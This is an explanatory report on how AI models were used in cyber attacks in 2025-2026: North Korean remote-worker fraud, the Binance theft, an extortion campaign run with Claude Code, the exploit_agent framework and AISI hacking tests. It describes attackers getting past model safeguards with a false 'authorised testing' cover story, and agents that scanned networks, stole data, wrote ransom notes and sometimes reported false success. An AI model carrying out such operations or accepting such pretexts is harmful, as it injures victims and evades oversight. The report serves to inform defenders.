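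*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) makes the fullest case for restraint. Maschmeyer argues that language models are good at detection, which defenders rely on, but struggle with the deception that attackers need. Automation lets an attacker do more work in less time, but it also adds errors and relies on familiar methods that a good defender will recognise. The best-resourced states gain least from it because they attack the best-defended targets. Maschmeyer expects AI to make conflict between states milder overall, although some states may gamble on a single dramatic strike as ordinary operations get harder, causing unintended escalation.

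Maschmeyer's April 2026 claim that models have trouble producing original exploits now looks outdated, since Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The point about stealth is better supported, because the ARTEX campaigns were noisy, but a service that wants access to as many networks as possible can accept noise and failed attempts.

A state should therefore be most cautious when it has one irreplaceable way into an important target, and less cautious in broad espionage and in defence, where waiting for a person can give an intruder time to do damage.

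American officers say that people are still in charge. In August 2026 Eubank said the Army had not "turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). But in October he said the command was constantly refining human oversight, so the present limits may not last (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Novotny, who had left his post by September, promised in April that Cyber Command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He also said that existing military rules, rather than new ones for AI, would protect places such as hospitals and schools.

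## North Korea and criminal gangs: AI for theft, fraud and extortion

North Korea's government hackers steal money as well as secrets, because international sanctions leave the country short of foreign currency. There is strong evidence that AI helps North Koreans get and keep jobs abroad under false names. There is only weak evidence that AI helped with the country's largest theft, in which hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

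### Remote workers who rely on Claude

North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies to earn money for the state. Thousands of men in China, Russia and elsewhere use American identities to get work at American and European firms, according to Fortune (2026). CrowdStrike found that this scheme doubled in volume in 2025 and is the most active North Korean operation the company tracks.

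Such a worker has to invent a career, pass the interviews and then do the job well enough to keep it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes workers who used Claude for all of this. Claude wrote their employment histories, fitted their CVs to job advertisements and helped them during live coding tests. About 80% of their use was consistent with a job they already held, and most of it was programming. Claude also wrote their messages to colleagues. In examples Anthropic reconstructed, they asked how to use Outlook and what a smiley in a message meant.

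Anthropic concluded that these North Korean workers could not write code or communicate professionally without AI. Earlier workers had spent years training at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, and the need for this training probably limited how many the regime could send. If AI removes that limit, North Korea can send more workers, and each can hold several jobs at once.

This may not be true of the whole scheme. Workers who need little help leave few traces in Claude's logs, and Anthropic did not disclose how many workers it studied. Fortune still describes the workers as trained in software development. The growth CrowdStrike saw in 2025 fits Anthropic's explanation, but investigators may also have become better at spotting false applicants.

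This is assisted fraud, since a person holds the job and answers to the employer. It can also lead to much larger crimes. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, said that North Korea increasingly carries out its biggest thefts by placing IT workers inside cryptocurrency companies, where they gain privileged access (quoted in Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025*). These workers can give hackers a password even if they cannot program without Claude.

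### False recruiters

Other North Korean hackers pose as recruiters. They offer a programmer an attractive job, arrange an interview and set a technical test with malware hidden in its files. If the programmer opens the files on a work laptop, the hackers may be able to reach the current employer's network. AI can help write the recruiter's profile, the messages and a believable test. The group that used Gemini to research defence jobs and salaries was preparing this kind of approach.

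North Korea was using social engineering before AI could contribute much to it. The Record describes a 2023 warning that the group TraderTraitor was posing as developers and recruiters on LinkedIn, Slack and other platforms. A 2024 FBI alert, *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks*, described approaches so well tailored that they often deceived people with considerable technical knowledge.

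Hackers running one such campaign opened four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of them before the hackers had sent any requests, and the hackers abandoned the other two. They still went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, either without AI or with another model.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance in roughly 20 minutes (Martin, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, 2026). Binance's first investigation suggested the hackers had compromised an engineer's laptop, used it to reach an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that they had stolen the private keys, the secret codes that control its wallets. It later said the hackers had used fake job interviews and malicious code (Digital Journal,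 *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist*, 2026).

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days after the theft. Chainalysis and another tracing firm, TRM Labs, had already linked the theft to North Korea with high confidence. The attribution is therefore fairly strong, although all three traced the same funds.

The claim that AI helped with the break-in is much weaker. Security experts told Bloomberg that the hackers may have used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that nobody has confirmed this, although the article's headline states it as fact. The experts pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks. But the FBI also blames TraderTraitor for the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025,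 so the group could have improved with practice. TRM Labs researchers thought AI might also have helped with earlier thefts in which the attackers manipulated people for weeks, but the attackers met some of those people in person, so AI could not have done all of the work.

There is better evidence of automation after the theft. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers spent days swapping the money between currencies in "thousands of seemingly automated transactions". Chainalysis had found that in 2025 North Korea moved more than 60% of its stolen funds in amounts below $500,000. Moving $3.25 billion once takes 6,500 transfers of $500,000, so automation is to be expected. An ordinary script can make these transfers without a language model. The laundering also does not show how the hackers got in, because it began after the withdrawals.

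### From stolen coins to weapons

North Korean hackers stole about $660 million in cryptocurrency in 2023 and $1.34 billion in 2024. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) puts the 2025 total at $2 billion, using Chainalysis's figures. The Binance theft was larger than those three years combined.

Binance got about $2.8 billion of the stolen funds frozen, according to Uren's *The Ritual Bitcoin Sacrifices Will Continue Until Security Improves* (2026). These funds were in stablecoins, tokens tied to an ordinary currency, which their issuers can usually freeze. Another $3.25 billion was in currencies that nobody can freeze, mainly bitcoin and ethereum. That amount alone is more than North Korea stole in all of 2025. PYMNTS's *Crypto Is Getting Better at Absorbing Hacks Than Preventing Them* (2026) reports that Binance had replaced all the stolen tokens by mid-November,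 but this did not recover any of them from the hackers.

North Korea still has to turn the stolen coins into money it can spend. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) explains that the proceeds can pass through organised crime, human intermediaries and cash, where investigators who follow only digital transactions can't trace them. North Korea may therefore receive much less than $3.25 billion, and receive it slowly.

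American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons and military programmes, as Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites UN monitors and American intelligence to link the stolen funds to nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The FBI estimates that the country's remote workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the same programmes.

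These general assessments do not trace money from a particular theft to a particular missile. That matters little, because stolen money spent on fuel or food frees other government money for weapons. An AI model that helps someone employed under a false identity build web pages can therefore contribute to a nuclear programme, even though nobody has asked it for anything dangerous.

### One extortionist and 17 organisations

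Criminals have given AI a larger role than North Korea is known to have given it. In the summer of 2025, shortly before the Chinese espionage campaign, one criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of remote access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It chose which data to take and read the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay. It then wrote each victim a ransom note, typically demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but left many tactical and strategic decisions to the model.

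An AI agent ran this operation. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do what might previously have required a team of sophisticated attackers. Anthropic did not disclose whether any victims paid, so it is unclear how profitable the extortion was.

Another criminal, based in Britain, sold ransomware that Claude had helped to write. The packages cost between $400 and $1,200 and had been on sale since at least January 2025. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written the encryption or the methods of avoiding detection without AI. This work used to require a good knowledge of cryptography and how Windows works internally. Claude only assisted the seller, but buyers could use the ransomware to attack people without any skill or AI of their own. The number of victims is unknown.

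### Thefts that take hours

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal built and launched a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. Google disclosed the case that September in *From Prompting to Autonomy*. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions into a team of agents. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, collected thousands of credentials, fixed errors and kept changing the addresses they attacked from. Because they worked from the first victim's cloud, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business.

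ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* compares this speed and scale with what larger, better-resourced groups usually achieve. It also counts the original break-in as part of the six hours, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* says the attacker broke in first and assembled the agents afterwards. In either case, the attacker had probably spent some time beforehand writing the instructions, and could reuse them in the next attack.

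The operation used old techniques, and agents ran it almost unattended once they had started. CyberInsider notes that Google's researchers did not consider it fully autonomous hacking. Google first reported an unattended attack two months later.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, worked in a similar way. One of them broke into a software supplier and used its systems to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. A token temporarily lets whoever holds it use an account without the password. AI agents did nearly all the work, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report.

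The number of victims was due in large part to the break-in at the supplier, which gave the attackers a way into all its customers. Copying a store of tokens is also not difficult once an intruder has found it. The agents helped more by making sense of unfamiliar systems that the people directing them often did not understand. Another compromise went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud in about three hours, close to the pace of the Chinese group Storm-0940 with ARTEX.

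The affiliates also stole companies' credentials for AI services, and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

| Crime | Level of AI involvement | Known victims | Time taken | What similar crimes needed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Agent-run | At least 17 organisations | About a month | Perhaps a skilled team |
| Sale of AI-written ransomware, 2025 | Assisted | Unknown | Unknown | Expertise in encryption and Windows |
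| Password theft disclosed by Google, 2026 | Agent-run | Thousands of credentials; number of organisations unknown | Under six hours | Usually a larger group |
| Suspected ShinyHunters supplier attack, 2026 | Agent-run | About 200 customers; tokens from over 40 tenants | About 34 hours for the tokens | Many skilled operators |

The last column contains the judgements of investigators and journalists, because nobody has timed comparable attacks with and without AI. The times also measure different things, so the fall from a month to six hours exaggerates how much faster criminals became. The month covers a series of extortions, while the six hours cover one automated theft, excluding anything the thief later did with the passwords.

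### What still separates states from criminals

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The criminal cases support this, and some criminals may be ahead of some state-backed groups. The Google report that described the six-hour theft also described a Chinese espionage group that had tried to build an agent for exploring targets but had not succeeded.

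The claim covers only labour and tools, though. States have other advantages, including intelligence collected over many years, such as the leaked keys that Vapor Panda gave its agents and Israel's access to Tehran's traffic cameras. Criminals collect stolen data too. One ShinyHunters suspect searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Such searches find only what careless companies expose, whereas a spy service can combine hacked material with informants and intercepted calls to reach a chosen target.

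States can also wait longer than criminals. They pay their hackers during months in which an operation earns nothing, and can keep access to a network for use in a future war. A criminal who waits risks losing access to a rival or through a routine password change. Patience can also bring in more money. If each of the 2025 extortionist's 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the roughly $1.5 billion North Korea took from Bybit. North Korea has also put far more human effort into its thefts than the extortionist did, using false employees and spending weeks cultivating targets.

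Access to suppliers distinguishes states from criminals less clearly than it used to. The ShinyHunters affiliates reached hundreds of companies through software suppliers, much as Storm-0940 reached its victims through ConnectWise. But a government can also place its own people at a supplier and support them for years, or order a supplier in its own country to cooperate, an authority that AI agents do not give criminals.

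Legal protection may be the most durable advantage North Korean hackers have over criminal gangs. North Korea will not arrest its hackers for robbing Binance, but the British ransomware seller lives where the police can make an arrest. American authorities have set up a joint task force against the remote-worker scheme and obtained several harsh prison sentences, yet they can do little about organisers in North Korea. Each extra week of an operation gives investigators more evidence, so long operations are safer for hackers with legal protection. Criminals can get some of this protection if a government finds them useful, as the ransomware gangs that took orders from Russian security services apparently did.

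## The first unattended attack and the time left to fix software flaws

In the campaigns described so far, a person chose the targets or stepped in during the attack. On 16 November 2026, Google reported that hackers had automated every step from a newly published patch to a break-in. Their software, which Google named exploit_agent, compared popular web applications before and after each update, inferred which vulnerability the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it, without needing human approval at any step.

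A website is safe from such a system only if its owner installs the patch before it attacks. Many owners take days or weeks to do so, but an automated attacker may need only hours.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Suppose an online shop's software has a fault that lets anyone open any customer's invoice. The maker issues an update with one new line, which checks that the visitor is logged in as that customer. Anyone who compares the two versions will see that the old one lacks this check. The update protects every shop that installs it, but attackers can also use it to learn how to open invoices at shops that haven't.

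An N-day is a publicly known flaw that only some users have patched. The Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes N-days as in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

Following that roadmap used to take skills that few people had, especially for programs with secret source code. In the same study, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 18 recent security patches for the browser Firefox, and it built eight working exploits by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when their safeguards were switched off, but fewer.

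*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because there is less material to study. A patch might change a hundred lines of code, while someone looking for a zero-day may have to search a million lines without knowing whether they contain a flaw. State-backed groups also work on known flaws. In May, Google described how North Korea's APT45 had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them.

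Installing patches once a month would have been far too slow to protect a company from the attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in the program. Once the flaws were public, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, the security firm GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written with the help of a model. In one network, the attackers went from their first foothold to administrator rights over the whole network within minutes.

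### What the operators had already done

Someone had to build exploit_agent, connect it to several AI models and decide which applications it should watch. A person also had to obtain the keys for those models, since one of the configuration files contained a comment instructing the user to enter them there and not in a chat. The operators may also have narrowed down the victims. Data on their server suggested that they were most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which would be unlikely if the system attacked every site that ran a popular application.

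The attack still counts as unattended, because people did this work before it started. In the Claude Code campaign of 2025, each new target required perhaps four to six human decisions, so doubling the number of victims took about twice as many decisions. With exploit_agent, the human work hardly grows with the number of victims.

It is less clear how much of each intrusion ran without people. Otto writes that no human was involved at any stage, but the Google statement he quotes covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and planting web shells, and a person may have run those. The stolen data on the server is good evidence that the operators had real victims, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent broke into all of them, since the operators may have got into some by guessing passwords.

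Google is the only source for this account, and it named no group or state. It concluded from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian, but the comments show at most what language the code's author used. Another script deleted the web shells of rival attackers, so the operators evidently expected to find other hackers on the same sites. That fits criminals competing for badly maintained websites better than spies looking for particular secrets.

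The operators also carelessly left their server exposed, which allowed Google to study the system. exploit_agent left conspicuous traces on the sites it attacked, and for now this makes such frameworks easier to detect. But the traces only help victims who check their logs, and a small entertainment site may have nobody to do that. Google considers it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using frameworks of this kind.

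Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" was unlikely before 2027, ISMS.online reported. Google's disclosure came six weeks before the start of 2027. The forecast may still hold, because breaking into websites through published flaws is hardly an advanced attack. But only two months before the disclosure, Google had said that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

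### Flaws that nobody has patched

The operators of exploit_agent relied on the people who wrote the patch to find the flaw, which is the hardest part of the job. Other attackers have used AI to find flaws.

In May 2026, Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believes was built with AI. It was the work of well-known criminals who had teamed up to attack many organisations at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular free tool for administering computers, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

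The program's developer had written in an exception that trusted certain logins, which contradicted the rule that everyone must pass the second check. Traditional scanning tools are good at finding inputs that crash a program, but this flaw did not cause a crash. Google says language models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can infer what the developer intended. This makes it more plausible that a model found the flaw as well as writing the exploit, although the direct evidence for AI's involvement is still the style of the code.

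A Chinese-speaking group went further by having agents search for zero-days around the clock. Anthropic thinks the group worked from Changsha, in Hunan province. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The agents examined the software of network devices, suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product in a laboratory. If an exploit failed, they revised it and tried again.

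One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. By comparison, Google counted about 11 zero-days a month being exploited worldwide in early 2026. The workflow's true total was probably lower, because agents often report success when they have failed. But in its own laboratory, the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. At government organisations in several countries, it also tried to break into the kinds of devices it had studied.

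Nobody has yet documented an attack in which agents found a zero-day and then used it on victims without human involvement. But both methods exist separately, and the Changsha group already ran its research and its intrusions side by side.

### More flaws to choose from

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August may have been an unusual month, and these figures do not show how many of the flaws were found with AI.

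According to the NCSC, major technology companies now fix hundreds of software flaws in a single update, and officials see the surge in discovered flaws as a sign that AI is already changing security.

Even if attackers exploit only a small, steady share of flaws, they will exploit more of them as the total grows. Suppose the share is 1% and recorded flaws double from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next. Attackers then exploit 1,000 flaws instead of 500. A security team that had one emergency a week might now have two, and must find them among twice as many records. Since attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of organisations, 500 more flaws probably mean many more attacks, unless attackers use each one less. However, if AI mostly finds trivial faults that no attacker wants, the exploited share should fall.

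The evidence on the number of attacks is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These observations can both be correct, because some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced manual ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new.

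### The PHP alarm

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two serious flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reports that AI discovered them. A day later, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were still running affected versions, and only about one million were running a fixed one. If AI could turn any patch into a mass attack within hours, the PHP2Shell patch was an ideal opportunity to do so.

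Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Spencer McIntyre of the security firm VulnCheck called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional" in an interview for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). They worked on researchers' test machines but not on normally configured servers, which shuffle where a program keeps its data in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location fails. VulnCheck found a way around this protection but said doing so was "far from trivial". The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report.

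Someone had probably already exploited the PHP flaws by 23 October, when dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had succeeded. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the security firm Dream later found that an attacker, whom it believes to be Chinese, had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 and written an exploit for that particular product. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only planted a web shell for later use. The attacker also stole passwords and keys from the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

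Dream found traces of Claude Code and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but the traces do not show how much of the work AI did. An attack on a European government body also showed signs of AI agents, and the intruders used the PHP flaws to reach password data and the secrets behind two-factor logins (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)).

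Public confirmation came after the attacks had begun. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before a patch was available. On 27 October, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported the first success that outside experts accepted, an attack on a decoy system run by the AI company Perplexity. By the end of the month, GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks.

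The PHP case therefore counts against the claim that AI makes every published flaw an immediate disaster, since only a handful of successes are known among 41 million exposed services. But it does little to rebut the claim that defenders have less time, because a careful attacker had a working exploit within about three days of the patch. The protection that stopped the junk exploits also applies mainly to flaws in how a program handles memory. It would not have helped the online shop that failed to check who was logged in, and exploit_agent targeted web applications, where such mistakes are common.

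### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Software makers are using AI to find flaws in their code. They have the first chance to do so because they have the code before anyone else and can fix it before release. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A British government project called DROMOS used AI to search live government systems and found hundreds of potential security problems.

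The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An intruder has to learn all this from the outside. The NCSC warned that the advantage "is not a given" and that realising it would take investment and clear direction.

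Six weeks earlier, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, had sounded much gloomier, arguing that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent can tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or does not. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences held or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed exploit usually does the attacker no harm, but a faulty patch can cut off a company's staff from its network, so a person has to consider each change and take responsibility for it.

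The two positions are compatible. Chismon was describing the limits on what defensive agents can safely do today, while the annual review describes what defenders could achieve if they overcame those limits. Until they do, attackers benefit from those limits.

Scale also favours attackers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that a criminal who wants money can fail nearly all the time. If agents attack 10,000 websites and succeed at 1% of them, the criminal has 100 victims, and the 9,900 failures cost very little. Skilled labour used to be too expensive for attacks on this scale, which protected small organisations that were not worth a hacker's time. The researchers want defenders to build strong hacking agents, keep them inside audited test networks and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.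 Spies and criminals adopted the testing tool ARTEX within months, which is a reason to take the restriction to test networks seriously.

Fixing flaws is a larger problem for defenders than finding them. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Much of the world's software depends on a few volunteers for this work, and a model can produce reports much faster than those volunteers can handle them. Attackers with a similar model may find the same flaws before they are fixed.

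Faster repair would not be enough either, because a patch protects only the users who install it. The NCSC's annual review notes that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws the victim was slow to patch. If AI helped maintainers publish thousands more patches, a system like exploit_agent could study every one, and companies with small IT departments would have more updates to install in less time.

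The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. It also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

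KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC went further, advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the test contained no planted flaw for them to find.

A company that runs an ordinary website can let updates install themselves and accept the occasional fault. A hospital or factory usually has to test a patch first, since a bad one could stop the machines it depends on, and it may not be able to finish testing within hours. Taking systems off the public internet helps in both cases, because it works even against flaws that nobody has found. For old equipment, it may be the only option besides replacement, because the makers of many such devices no longer issue patches. The NCSC expects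 attackers to use AI against known flaws in outdated technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

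## Claude Mythos: how strong hacking ability is restricted, copied and stolen

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. About 50 organisations could use it. Seven months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well as the next version of Mythos in British hacking tests.

### What Mythos could do and who could use it

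Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

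Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, including some who might release their models carelessly. It also feared that Mythos would make large-scale AI attacks more likely that year, according to Nolan (2026). It had no safeguards it trusted to block the most dangerous answers, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could fix widely used software, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical programs. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, after the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

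Anthropic controlled access to the model better than it controlled information about the model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that a content management system error revealed the model's existence before the launch, which led Anthropic to announce it earlier than planned.

In June 2026, the month Anthropic released Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed a much blunter restriction. It ordered the company to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

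Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with filters that block less of their work. This process replaced Anthropic's list of chosen partners, who moved to a tier called Specialized Access. The programme began with Mythos 5.1 and covers later models, including Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

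### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed independent results. One of its two kinds of test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

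These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an intrusion may take dozens of steps. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack, which British and American testers later used to test Kimi K3. The model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to take control of all of it within 100 million tokens.

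Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A month later, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

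OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder reports that AISI saw the new hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough programming agent will probably find that it can also hack well, even if the company never planned for that.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of every eight months. The new rate implies an almost sixfold increase in a year, compared with less than threefold at the old rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends, though two models are too few to establish a new trend.

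In response, AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones and lacked the planted route that the earlier range's designers had left for the model to find. The NCSC reviewed its design. AISI expected Zero Energy to last a long time, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they finished, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports.

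*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is still compatible with a true success rate of slightly under 80%, but even that rate would be good enough for an attacker at $168 per attempt.

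| Results published | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
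| December 2026 | Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Doing Life | 3 of 10 |

The way the models worked had also changed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January. They typically solved a hacking task on the first try or not at all, because they failed to correct their errors or change their approach. By contrast, the two Astra models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools.

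The security firm Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that what humans consider difficult is not a very good guide to what is difficult for these models. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

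### Why a test score is not a real attack

Nobody is watching the network in The Last Ones, and a model's score does not fall when it does something that would have set off an alarm. A model could try 300 stolen passwords in a row on one machine without being stopped or penalized. At a bank, the account might lock after the fifth attempt, and an analyst might disconnect the machine that the guesses came from. A high score therefore shows that a model can find a way through a network, but not that it can do so before someone stops it.

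This matters because AI agents are often noisy. Britain's NCSC found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time were fairly easy to detect, and investigators later saw the same in the ARTEX campaigns.

Zero Energy is a better imitation of a well-run network, but it had no security team either. A setup mistake also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. An attacker would first have to get round the safeguards, as the operators of the Claude Code campaign did.

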